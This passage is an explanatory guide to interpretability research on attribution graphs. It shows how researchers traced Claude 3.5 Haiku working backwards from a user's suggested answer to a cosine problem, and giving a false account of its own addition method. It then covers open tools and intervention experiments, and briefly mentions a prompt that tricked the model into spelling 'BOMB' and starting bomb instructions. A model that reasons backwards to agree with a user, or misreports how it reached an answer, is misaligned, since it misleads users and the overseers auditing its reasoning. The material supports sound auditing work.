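It can't replace the inhibition experiments, however, because a chain of thought can end at the suggested answer even if the model didn't work backwards. For example, the model might guess the cosine independently and then change the last step to reach the suggested answer. The graph and the inhibition experiments are evidence against this, because they concern the intermediate value, which the model computes before its final answer.

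The user also suggested answers to the square-root problem. Different suggestions led to some second-guessing in the text, but the model always returned to the correct answer, so it doesn't follow every number a user proposes. The natural explanation is that it uses the suggestion when it can't do the calculation. But that explanation rests on one easy problem and one hard one, which differ in more than difficulty, since square roots of small whole numbers are also much more common in text than cosines of large ones. To test it properly, a researcher would need problems ranging from easy to impossible, and would look for the point at which the model starts using the suggestion.

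Another useful variation would be to suggest an answer that no correct working could reach. If the user suggested 6, a model working backwards from the suggestion alone would write 1.2 for the cosine, which is impossible because a cosine is never larger than 1. A model that also took this limit into account might dispute the suggestion or change a different step.

### What the study doesn't explain

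The graph shows how the user's suggested answer of 4 influenced the intermediate value, but not why the model attended to the suggestion. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a notable gap. Their method holds attention patterns fixed, so it can't trace the cause. They conjecture that features for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or for using hints might be responsible, but their graphs don't show such features.

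"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" calls the suggested-answer case "motivated reasoning", and Anthropic describes the model's argument as one designed to agree with the user. Both descriptions suggest that the model was trying to please, but the experiments show only that the intermediate value depended on the number the user gave. The same dependence would appear if the model treated the user's hand calculation as good evidence, or if it tended to reuse any number in the prompt when it couldn't find one of its own. One way to separate these explanations would be to vary where the 4 comes from. For instance, if the model also worked backwards from a 4 that the prompt attributed to a faulty calculator, trust in the source could hardly be the reason.

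The prompts were also artificial, as the investigators acknowledge. They wrote a problem that the model couldn't solve and, in one version, supplied an answer for it to work back from. Unfaithful reasoning does occur without such prompts: *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* found that this same model gave contradictory answers to paired questions. But those cases would be harder to study with a graph. In the cosine problem, the investigators knew that a path from the user's suggestion would have to start at a particular 4. If a general bias towards answering yes leads a model to argue that one river is longer than another, no single token in the prompt corresponds to that bias, and an investigator wouldn't know where to look.

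The search was easier than a real audit would be because the researchers already had a clear guess about what they would find. A path from 4 through division by 5 to 0.8 is easy to recognise for someone who suspects it. Someone who started with only the model's text might group the features differently or stop after finding some plausible arithmetic. The later experiments protect against a wholly mistaken reading, since altering features unrelated to the answer wouldn't have changed it. They offer less protection against an incomplete reading, which would miss anything the model used besides the user's suggestion.

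The study also does not show how often models reason backwards. Its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and its examples come from those successes. The study presents them as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and acknowledges that they are a biased sample. It also raises the question of whether unfaithful reasoning leaves a recognisable pattern across many prompts, which would allow researchers to detect it automatically.

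### Working backwards in a poem

The same paper also shows the model working backwards without misleading anyone. The researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

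They then built a graph for the word "like", in the middle of the line. The planned "rabbit" contributed to that word too, through features for making comparisons. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose different words in the middle of the line, which led up to "habit" instead. They also inserted a planned word, either "rabbit" or "green", into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the new line ended in that word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated, so the model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack some of the features.

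In both the poem and the cosine problem, an end point fixed in advance affects the words that lead up to it. The model chose the rhyme in the poem, and the user suggested the answer in the cosine problem. The poem doesn't mislead readers, because a poem implies nothing about the order in which its words were chosen. Mathematical working, however, presents each line as the reason for the next. A backward path in a graph is therefore not enough to show that a chain of thought is unfaithful, and an investigator also has to consider what the text implies about how the answer was reached. A proof that opens with "we want to reach 4, so we need 0.8" could have a similar graph to the cosine example without misleading the reader.

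### How the model adds 36 and 59

In the addition case, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" with no suggested answer, and the model correctly completed it with 95. To find out what each feature does, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when the feature was active, with one number along each axis. A feature that responds to sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, while one that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 appears as a regular grid of dots.

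The graph for 95 contains two main pathways that work in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum. In it, a feature for adding something near 57 leads to a second feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to a third for sums near 92.

The other pathway finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 9 lead to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The researchers call this a lookup-table feature because it matches a combination of digits to a memorised result. The lookup-table feature then leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.

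Neither pathway gives the answer on its own, since many numbers end in 5 and the estimate of 92 is off by 3. But the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two pathways together give the answer. In general, if the last digit is right, an estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is enough to identify it.

The method taught in schools adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5 and carries the 1, then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9 for the tens digit. The model's two pathways have no step that corresponds to carrying the 1, and the tens digit comes from the estimate instead.

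The lookup-table feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in texts that contain no written sum. In a list of references, the model had to give the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature was active here, along with features for journals founded around 1960. When the researchers replaced the lookup-table feature with one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. This supports their interpretation of the feature and shows that the model can add numbers even when its text doesn't mention a calculation.

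The same features can contribute to an answer that requires another step. For the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model writes 27. Features for 4 + 5 push it towards writing 9, but other features detect that the expression continues with a multiplication, and the model uses the 9 internally instead. So a model may have computed an intermediate value that doesn't appear in its text.

### The model's account of its addition

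Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add 3 + 5 + 1 to get 9 for the tens.

To check whether the model had switched to the school method in this conversation, the researchers built a new graph for the 95 in its first reply. It contained the same sets of features as the graph for the shorter prompt, so the model's explanation of how it had reached its answer was false.

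The model's explanation is partly true. The model did combine a 6 and a 9 to find that the sum ends in 5, as many people do from memory. But the explanation leaves out the estimate near 92, and it mentions a carried 1 that has no counterpart in the graph. Every line of it is correct arithmetic, so a user could rely on it to check the answer, but it would mislead a researcher about how language models add.

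The explanation also comes after the answer, so in one sense it had to end at 95. The school method gives 95 anyway, so the model didn't need to adjust any step to reach it, and nobody had suggested an answer. This differs from the motivated reasoning in the cosine problem, where the model chose an intermediate value because it led to the suggested answer.

The mismatch probably arises because the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Training rewarded it for predicting the right numbers, and it developed an internal method that did so. It learned to explain addition from text written by people, who usually describe carrying. Nothing in this process required the explanation to match the method. Anthropic says only that the result may reflect this difference. That caution is justified because the researchers traced the origin of the 95, and a graph of that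 token can't show where the words of the explanation came from.

The result applies to explanations that a model gives after answering, and it doesn't directly extend to a chain of thought written before the answer. If the user had asked for the working first, the model would have written the 15 and the carried 1 into the text, where later forward passes could use them. The model might then have used the carry to add the tens, in which case the same words would be a faithful description. Checking whether it did would require another graph.

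When Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken discussed this work on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the model was compared to a tennis player. She probably couldn't describe how she hits the ball, even if she reported her thoughts faithfully, but sensors on every part of her body would record the movements. The comparison fits the addition case well, because a player who gives a textbook account of her stroke isn't lying. Asking the model again, or asking it to be honest, may not help, because if it has no access to its own method, a sincere answer can be just as wrong as an insincere one.

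Patel also concluded from the addition example that a model may often be able to describe the correct procedure for a task while using a worse one, which it could itself criticise, and Bricken agreed. The example only partly supports this. The model's method differs from the one it describes, but it gives the right answer here. The school method would also take more consecutive steps for longer numbers, because each carry can depend on the one before. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a method that works on the size and the last digit at the same time may suit it better.

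### Telling the cases apart

The two cosine cases are more alike than the terms "bullshitting" and "motivated reasoning" suggest. In both, the text gives a value for a cosine that the model apparently never calculated. The difference is that the investigators found a source for the number only in the motivated reasoning case. If the transcoder used for the hinted problem had lacked the "divide by 5" features, they might have seen only an unexplained 8 and concluded that the model had guessed.

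An investigator who finds no calculation behind a number should therefore look for other sources before calling it invented. The prompt may contain an answer that the model could have worked back from, even if nobody meant it as a hint. This might be a value in a homework problem's marking scheme or the output that a software test expects. Changing that value and rerunning the model is a quick way to check whether the written steps depend on it.

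This test wouldn't work in the addition case, because the prompt contains no suggested answer to replace. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't help either, since it is correct. The investigator has to compare the explanation with a graph of the original answer, 95, because only that graph can show whether the model carried anything when it did the sum. A graph of the "1" in the explanation would show why the model wrote that token there.

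The three cases also affect the user differently. In the addition case, the user gets a correct answer and a wrong idea of how the model works. In the cosine case without a hint, the user gets a number with no known basis. In the cosine case with a hint, the model appears to confirm the user's mistake. This last case is probably the most harmful in practice, because people who mention their own result along with a problem often want to know whether it is right, and the model's working would look the same to them whether it had checked the result or just divided it by 5.

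## Producing and reading a graph with open tools

Anyone with a web browser can build an attribution graph for a small open model, usually within seconds. Reading the graph takes far longer, because the investigator has to choose which token to explain, trace its causes back towards the prompt, work out what each feature stands for, and reduce hundreds of nodes to a diagram simple enough to test.

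### Which models outsiders can graph

Building a graph requires the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because the investigator has to run the model and record its internal vectors. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their frontier models private, and their services return text rather than internal vectors, so outsiders cannot graph these models.

People outside a developer can look at the graphs it has published. Neuronpedia displays the graphs from Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, as its founder Johnny Lin explains in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025). A sceptic can use these to check how the researchers labelled their features. But nobody outside Anthropic can change the user's suggested answer in the cosine problem and build a new graph to see what changes.

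Open weights alone aren't enough either. The model also needs a transcoder for every MLP layer, and someone has to have trained it. The documentation by Hanna and colleagues for circuit-tracer, the open-source library for building these graphs, lists the following sets:

| Model | Developer | Public transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Google | PLT; CLTs with 426,000 and 2.5 million features |
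| Llama 3.2 1B | Meta | PLT; CLT with 524,000 features |
| Qwen3, five sizes from 0.6B to 14B | Alibaba | PLTs |
| Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B | Google | PLTs for base and instruction-tuned versions |
| GPT-OSS 20B | OpenAI | CLT |

B and M stand for billions and millions of parameters. The Gemma 3 transcoders belong to a collection released in December 2025 and announced in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

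Not every newer open model on Neuronpedia has features that an investigator can use to build a graph. In late 2026, for example, the site's feature sets for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 were sparse autoencoders, which this method can't use because they don't connect an MLP layer's input to its output.

The Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS 20B are the most useful in the table for checking written reasoning, because they write out long chains of thought before answering. When Neuronpedia added Qwen3 4B in August 2025, Lin's *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (2025) suggested comparing the model's internal reasoning with its visible reasoning. These models are much weaker than the closed ones people worry about most. If Qwen3 4B works backwards from a suggested answer, that is a reason to look for the same behaviour in a larger model, but the larger model may be able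 to do the calculation instead.

### The library and the website

The circuit-tracer library computes the graph for a prompt, opens it in an interactive viewer, and runs experiments that set chosen features to new values and measure the effect on the output. According to Anthropic, two researchers on its fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed the library with two of the scientists behind the original method. A user can produce a graph from a prompt with a few lines of Python or a single terminal command.

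Neuronpedia offers the same functions without any code. The user types a prompt, picks a model and gets a graph with a web address that others can open. The address also records which nodes the user has selected and how they are grouped, so the user can share an interpretation as a link. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* (2025) announced two additions that help with checking a chain of thought. The site now shows replacement and completeness scores below the user's selection, and a "Remix" button lets the user edit the prompt and build a second graph. For Gemma 2 2B, the user can also switch between per-layer and cross-layer transcoders.

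The website is less suitable for long texts. In August 2025 Lin said prompts were limited to 64 tokens and that he planned to raise the limit. A maths problem with a few lines of working can easily exceed that, so a serious check of a chain of thought will probably need a local installation.

To make a graph reproducible, an investigator should record the source of the software as well as the version, the transcoder set and the pruning settings. The source matters because the copy of circuit-tracer on PyPI, the standard index of Python packages, (version 0.5.0 as of May 2026) comes from a different code repository than the one its documentation asks researchers to cite.

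The library also now supports more models. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) announced a version that can run any model written for Transformers, a widely used software library, once the user supplies a short mapping of the model's parts. The user still has to find or train the transcoders.

*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes graphs for Qwen3 1.7B that include attention features as well as the usual ones, using a method from the research group OpenMOSS. Selecting an attention feature shows what caused it to attend from one position to another. This could help explain why the model in the cosine study attended to the user's suggestion, which that study left open. So far, Neuronpedia offers such graphs only for Qwen3 1.7B, a small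 model.

### Hardware, and the cost of a new transcoder

Producing a graph for Gemma 2 2B requires a graphics processor (GPU) with about 15 GB of memory, which Google Colab provides for free. Hanna and colleagues recommend up to 40 GB for larger models. The transcoders are often much larger than the model, so by default the library keeps their decoder vectors on disk and loads them when needed. Gemma 3 requires a newer, experimental part of the software that is slower and uses memory less efficiently.

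Longer texts also take more computation, because the number of active features grows with the number of tokens. By default the library handles at most 7,500 feature nodes. If about a hundred features are active at each position, as in Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders, a text of 75 tokens reaches this limit. A 500-token chain of thought would have about 50,000 active features. The investigator can raise the limit on a large enough machine or shorten the text, but shortening it may change how the model behaves.

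Several Gemma 3 models come with transcoders of different widths (numbers of features per layer). *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests that users may prefer about 16,000 features per layer to 262,000, because graphs made with wider transcoders take a lot of compute, especially for bigger models. Wider transcoders allow a richer analysis, so one sensible approach is to start with the narrow set and repeat the important graphs with the wide one.

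*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* also recommends transcoders with a skip connection, an extra linear route directly from the layer's input to its output. The evidence from other models is less clear. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by five organisations, found that skip connections made reconstruction more accurate on GPT-2 but generally did not improve the replacement score. They gave some advantage on Llama 3.2 1B. An investigator can compare the scores of transcoders with and without the skip connection on the prompt being studied.

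If a model has no public transcoder, someone has to train one. Draye and colleagues, for example, trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B on 300 million tokens, which took 17 hours on eight H100 chips. The CLT has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, about a million in total. Each feature writes to its own layer and all later ones, so the CLT has roughly 18 billion decoder parameters, compared with about one billion parameters in Llama.

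Storage can be as much of an obstacle as computing time. The training program reads the model's internal vectors repeatedly, so it helps to compute them once and save them. For this run they would have filled about 20 TB. CLT-Forge, the library that Draye and colleagues wrote for the purpose, reduced this to around 4 TB by storing each number with less precision and compressing the result. The lower precision adds a 12.5% error to the stored vectors. A laboratory without that much disk space can compute the vectors during training instead, which takes longer if they are needed more than a few times.

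Training does not label the transcoder's features. The software has to run the transcoder over millions of tokens to find texts that activate each feature. Without these examples, a node in the graph is identified only by a number. CLT-Forge finds the examples automatically and can use a language model to propose a label for each feature.

Using the model's own neurons as nodes, instead of transcoder features, saves the compute needed to train a transcoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons form as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, and they built a tracing method on this finding. An investigator could use it on an open model for which nobody has trained a transcoder, but would still have to work out what each neuron does.

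### Choosing the token to explain

A graph explains one next-token prediction, so the investigator has to find the prediction that determines the result of the disputed step. For the cosine problem with the suggested answer of 4, this is the intermediate value 0.8 rather than the final 4. By the time the model writes the 4, its text already contains "0.8" and a multiplication by 5. A graph of the last token might therefore show that the model really multiplied those two numbers, without showing where the 0.8 came from.

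The prompt for the graph is everything before the chosen token: the user's message, the formatting that separates it from the model's reply, and the reply so far. If the model splits "0.8" into separate tokens for "0", "." and "8", the prompt should end after the decimal point, so that the graph explains the 8. The investigator should use the value's first appearance, because later ones may be copies of it.

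It also helps to check how likely the model was to write that token. Hanna and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B gave "Austin" a probability of 44.1% on a version of the Dallas prompt, which asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The next most likely token was "not", at 7.7%. "Austin" was clearly the most likely token, but sampling tokens by probability would still produce something else more than half the time. When the top two tokens are nearly equally likely, the choice between them may depend on small effects that pruning removes.

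For a close choice between two tokens, the investigator can make the graph's target the difference between their logits. The accurate cosine in radians, 0.755, has a 7 after the decimal point, where the model wrote 8. A graph for the logit of "8" minus the logit of "7" would show what favoured 8 over 7. Features that raise all digits equally, for example because a number has to come next, cancel out. This doesn't fully explain why the model didn't write 7, because the calculation that would have produced it may never have happened, in which case it would have no nodes in the graph.

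### Checking how much the graph explains

The investigator should check the graph's completeness and replacement scores before tracing any path. If too much influence comes from error nodes, tracing paths probably won't yield anything useful. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey et al.) reports that error nodes are often so common that researchers can't trace the important circuits.

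The scores are easiest to judge against those for other prompts on the same model and transcoder. If the simple control problem scores well and the disputed one doesn't, a calculation missing from the disputed problem's graph is only weak evidence that the model didn't do it. The square root of 0.64 was the simple control for the cosine problems.

Both scores describe the whole graph, so they can be high even when the step that matters is poorly explained. For example, the completeness score might be 0.85 while the feature that seems to produce the disputed number gets half its input from error nodes. The investigator then knows less about that number than the score suggests. It helps to check the error share for each node on the path and note it next to the node's label.

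Neuronpedia's scores for the selected nodes are useful at the end of the reading because they show how much of the explanation was lost in reducing hundreds of nodes to a small diagram.

### Tracing back from the output

The viewer shows the graph in four panels. The largest has the prompt tokens along the bottom, the model's layers stacked above them, and the output at the top. Clicking on a node opens a list in the second panel of the nodes that contribute most to it and the nodes it contributes most to. The third panel shows example texts for the selected feature and the output tokens it makes more or less likely. The fourth holds the nodes the reader has chosen to keep.

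The investigator starts at the disputed output token and looks at its strongest inputs, which are often features that promote a specific word or number, such as "say Austin" or "say 8". The investigator then looks at the strongest inputs to each of those features, keeps the ones that seem relevant, and continues until the path reaches a prompt token or an error node. When backward reasoning is suspected, the investigator mainly needs to find out which token each path leads back to. In the cosine problem, this could be a number in the problem or the user's suggested 4.

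Following only the strongest edge can mislead an investigator, because a node's input may consist of one edge of 0.3 and ten edges of 0.1 that all carry the same information. The investigator should add up weak inputs with related meanings before dismissing them. Edges can also be negative, and a feature that lowers the logit of the disputed token is evidence too. If a feature for doubt or for "unknown answer" opposes the number the model wrote, the investigator should re-examine the confidence the model expressed in its text.

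A second graph for a slightly different prompt often makes the first easier to read. The investigator can change the suggested answer from 4 to 3, build a new graph and compare the two. Features that appear in both probably relate to the format of the answer or the topic of the problem. Features that change with the number are more likely to be on the path from the suggestion to the working.

### Working out what a feature means

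The software finds example texts for each feature by running the model over a large collection of text and recording how strongly the feature responds. It groups the texts by strength of response and shows a sample from each group. The texts with the strongest responses are usually the most informative. But if the feature is only weakly active on the investigator's prompt, examples with similarly weak responses may be a better guide to what the feature is doing in that prompt.

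Features fall roughly into two kinds. Some respond to what the model has just read, such as a mention of Texas, and a reader can recognise them from the highlighted words in the examples. Others promote what the model is about to write. Their highlighted words may have nothing obvious in common, so the reader has to look at the tokens that follow them.

Lin gives an example close to the cosine problem. One feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B is active just before the digit 8. Neuronpedia's older labelling method, in which a language model describes the highlighted tokens, produced the label "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model. The tokens that the feature promotes were also unrelated to the number 8. Only the text after the highlighted tokens showed that the label should be "say 8". Someone who relied on the old label while looking for the source of a 0.8 might well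 have ignored this node.

The old method described another feature, in layer 21, as a mixture of locations, political words and code. The tokens this feature promotes are names of cities. Neuronpedia's newer method, which also considers promoted tokens and the tokens that follow each example, labels the feature "cities". Lin expects the newer method to do worse on subtle patterns that extend over longer texts, though he hadn't found a case. As of June 2025, Neuronpedia had applied it only to layers 16 to 25 of the Gemma 2 2B transcoders.

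Automatic labels are useful for finding features, but the investigator should read the examples for every feature that supports the conclusion. The investigator can also test a label by writing new sentences and checking whether the feature responds as expected. For features that deal with numbers, text examples may be too varied to show the pattern, and a plot of the feature's activity over many sums, like those in the addition study, works better.

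### The Dallas prompt, from graph to diagram

The standard teaching example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", for which the correct next word is "Austin". A person would answer in two steps, first finding that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas. A model could do the same, or it could go directly from Dallas to Austin because the two names appeared together so often in its training data.

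Hanna and colleagues share an annotated graph of this prompt for Gemma 2 2B. They set the pruning threshold to 0.6 for this view, lower than the default of 0.8, and then selected 26 nodes by hand. One is the output "Austin", three are the tokens "capital", "state" and "Dallas", and the remaining 22 are features. They placed 19 of these features in five supernodes, groups of features that appear to play the same role:

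| Supernode | Token where the features are active | Number of features | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "capital" | "capital" | 5 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 15 |
| "state" | "state" | 2 | 0, 6 |
| "Texas" | "Dallas" | 6 | 4, 7, 14, 16, 19, 20 |
| "preposition followed by place name" | "is" | 2 | 18, 19 |
| "capital cities / say a capital city" | "is" | 4 | 7, 16, 17, 21 |

The three features left on their own are all active at "is", the last token of the prompt. One of them is the layer-20 feature that also appears in the "Texas" group. A feature that is active at two positions has two nodes in the graph, which can have different causes and effects.

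The paper mentions a cross-layer transcoder for this example, but the shared graph appears to use the per-layer transcoders from the earlier Gemma Scope collection. The layer-21 feature in the last supernode has the same number as the feature Neuronpedia labels "cities" in that collection. Per-layer transcoders would also explain why "Texas" takes six features in six layers, since their graphs tend to repeat a concept from layer to layer.

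Grouping these features makes the diagram much simpler, but it takes judgement. The six "Texas" features respond to related texts and are all active at "Dallas", but someone else might separate the early ones, which could stand for Texan cities, from the later ones, which could stand for the state. The "say a capital city" group similarly combines features across 14 layers. A good way to check a group is to compare where its members receive input from and where they send output. If these differ, the group puts features that do different jobs under one label.

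With the groups in place, the main routes to the answer are short enough to write out:

- "Dallas" → Texas → say Austin → "Austin"
- "capital" → say a capital → say Austin → "Austin"
- "Dallas" → "Austin"

The first two routes together make up the two-step reasoning. One supplies the state, the other supplies the type of answer, and "Austin" fits both. Lindsey and colleagues found these routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* reports the same steps in Gemma 2 2B.

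The "Texas" features in the Gemma graph are active at "Dallas", so the model has identified the state before it reaches the last word of the prompt. That doesn't prove it did so in order to answer the question, because the same features may be active whenever a text mentions Dallas. An investigator could check this by looking at their activity in a sentence about Dallas that has nothing to do with states or capitals.

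### The direct path beside the two steps

The third route skips Texas. Both studies found such a shortcut alongside the two-step path, so neither model relies on a single path to the answer. A reader who looked only for the expected steps could diagram them and miss the shortcut.

The investigator can estimate how much influence takes each route from the indirect influence matrix B and the table of shares A behind it. After noting the entry of B for "Dallas" and "Austin", the investigator deletes the Texas features from A, leaves the other shares unchanged, and recalculates. The new value, B′, includes only paths that avoid Texas, so

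share of influence through Texas = 1 − B′/B

If B is 0.40 and B′ is 0.10, for example, three quarters of the influence of "Dallas" passes through the Texas features.

A path that avoids the Texas group may only look like a shortcut. The transcoder may have a Dallas feature whose output already contains information about Texas, or the reader may have overlooked a poorly labelled Texas feature. A CLT may also have merged the two steps into one. Comparing the CLT and PLT graphs on Neuronpedia is a quick way to check whether the shortcut depends on the transcoder. If it appears in both, it is less likely to be an artefact.

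The shortcut makes it harder to judge whether a written explanation is faithful. Suppose the model explains that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. This explanation is partly accurate because the two-step path exists, but it omits the direct association. Whether the omission matters depends on how much each path contributes. If the answer would have been the same without the Texas step, the explanation misrepresents what the answer depended on.

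When a model writes a chain of thought, each written step becomes part of the text from which it predicts the answer. If it writes "Dallas is in Texas" before answering "Austin", a graph for "Austin" could lead back to the written "Texas", which would suggest that the model used its written reasoning. The graph could also lead back mainly to "Dallas" in the question, in which case the written step had little influence on the answer. The graph for the original prompt can't distinguish these cases, because it contains no written step.

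### Writing down predictions

The finished diagram is a hypothesis, which the investigator tests in the original model by suppressing features or replacing them, for example swapping the Texas features for California ones. The investigator should first write down what results to expect if the diagram is correct. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their feature labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention, so they could not adjust a group afterwards to fit the results.

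A useful prediction specifies what should stay the same as well as what should change. For the Dallas diagram, the list might look like this:

| Features suppressed | Should become less active | Should stay about the same | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas, say Austin | say a capital | The capital of another state |
| capital | say a capital, say Austin | Texas | Something other than a capital |
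| say a capital | say Austin | Texas | Something other than a capital |

The unchanged features matter because a strong intervention can disturb the whole model. If suppressing the Dallas features also switched off "say a capital", the drop in the probability of "Austin" would be weak evidence for the diagram, since many kinds of damage could cause the same drop. Lindsey and colleagues found that suppressing the Dallas features left "say a capital" largely unaffected in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

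The investigator also needs a separate prediction for the shortcut. If the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" is real, moderately suppressing the Texas features should make "Austin" less likely, but "Dallas" should still give it some support. The investigator should decide in advance how large a remaining probability would count as evidence for the shortcut, because almost any result between zero and the original value could otherwise seem to fit.

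The same approach works for a disputed chain of thought. An investigator may think that a model derived 0.8 from the 4 the user suggested. They can then predict that suppressing the "4" features at that position will make the 8 less likely, and that suppressing the features for an unrelated number elsewhere in the prompt won't. The position matters because the cosine problem has another 4 in 23,423.

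### How long reading takes, and where it goes wrong

Ameisen and colleagues report that even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Reading 20,000 edges at five seconds each would take almost 28 hours, so researchers follow the strongest paths and ignore most of the rest. Two careful people can easily follow different paths. In its summary for general readers, Anthropic estimated that it takes a person a few hours to understand a circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words.

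Producing graphs is quick compared with reading them. By August 2025, Neuronpedia's users had generated more than 7,000. Hanna and colleagues describe labelling features and forming supernodes as "highly manual processes", and attempts to automate this work are recent. The number of steps an investigator can check in an audit of written reasoning therefore depends mainly on reading time. A 500-token chain of thought has 500 possible graphs. At three hours each, reading them all would take 1,500 hours, so the investigator has to select the few tokens where an important number or decision first appears.

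Some errors come from the labels. Lindsey and colleagues describe the short labels in their graphs as very rough interpretations that miss considerable detail. Labels also tend to persist. If a reader labels a feature "4 / 5 → 0.8" after seeing a few matching examples, every later path through that node will look like division, even if the feature is also active for other ways of arriving at 0.8.

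Expectations can also influence the reading. Someone who suspects that a model worked backwards will look first for a path from the user's suggestion, and will probably stop on finding one. The graph may contain an equally strong path from the problem itself, so it is a good idea to search just as hard for the honest explanation, and to record the strength of both paths even if only one appears in the final diagram.

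Investigators can also check how much a reading depends on the reader. One person builds the graph and shares it without groups or labels. A second person, who hasn't seen the first reading or heard which explanation it supports, traces the same token and draws a separate diagram. The two can compare which prompt tokens they identified as the source, which features they kept and how they grouped them. If they disagree about the source of the disputed number, they should choose an experiment that would distinguish between their diagrams before either runs one.

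## Testing a reading by intervening in the model

Any reading of an attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because the graph describes the local replacement model, which may reach the same output by different methods. Investigators test the hypothesis by changing features inside the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, such as a straight line that touches a curve at one point and departs from it further along. They use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean how similarly the replacement model and the original model respond to a change. This property of the transcoder is separate from the faithfulness of a chain of thought. A transcoder could match every MLP output on its training text and still have learned a different function, which would only show on unfamiliar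 inputs.

### Inhibiting and injecting features

Suppose a feature has activation a on the prompt and writes the vector d(ℓ) at layer ℓ. Multiplying its activation by M changes the MLP output at that layer by

(M − 1) × a × d(ℓ)

Multiplying a feature's activation by 0 removes the feature, and multiplying it by −1 reverses it. Removal is often too weak to change the model's answer, so researchers usually inhibit features with a negative multiplier. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that removal is too weak because their features capture only part of each mechanism. They describe their choice of strengths as ad hoc.

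One experiment used the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The "say _A" group contains a single feature, which promotes an A as the second letter. Reversing this feature had only a minor effect on the output, while reversing it at five times its natural strength (M = −5) had a noticeable one. A weak effect was expected, because the group works mainly through other features. But a result that appears only at five times the natural strength is less convincing, because the model may never be in such a state on ordinary text.

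Investigators can also inject a feature that was inactive or only weakly active. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a prompt that tricked Claude 3.5 Haiku into spelling "BOMB" from the first letters of other words and then starting to explain how to make one. They suspected that the model hadn't connected the word with the request for instructions. When they activated a "make a bomb" feature at the word "BOMB", at ten times the activation it reached later in the reply, the model could refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general, at a range of strengths, raised the probability of a refusal to 6% at most and never made it the most likely outcome. This comparison shows that strongly activating just any related feature wasn't enough to make the model refuse.

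### Swapping Texas for California

On the prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, inhibiting features gave the results expected if the model reaches its answer in two steps, through Texas. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features made the model name other state capitals, and inhibiting the "say a capital" features made it write something other than a capital. These results show that both groups of features matter, but the predictions were fairly loose, since many wrong words would have counted as a success.

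Swapping features allows a much more exact prediction. Lindsey and colleagues built a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found a group of California features where the first graph had Texas features. They then inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

General damage to the model would be very unlikely to produce that word. The prompt still mentioned Dallas and nothing in it pointed to California, so the later part of the computation must have used the state the researchers had put in. Swapping in other places also worked, but some places that weren't US states needed a stronger injection. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places may fit less naturally into this circuit.

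The swap shows that the model can find a capital from its representation of a state, and that a strong enough change to that representation determines the answer. It doesn't rule out the direct route from Dallas to Austin, which their graph also contains, or measure how much the Texas step contributes when nobody intervenes. An investigator can also check whether the injected features stand for California in general or simply promote the word "Sacramento" by injecting them into a prompt that asks which state Dallas is in. If they stand for California, the model should answer "California".

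Predictions this specific have to be made before the experiment, because an explanation devised afterward may fit one result and fail on the next. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6 in the sum 36 + 59, the model answered 98 instead of 95. This could mean that the model added the 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers advise taking such patterns "with a grain of salt".

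### Constrained patching and the intervention layer

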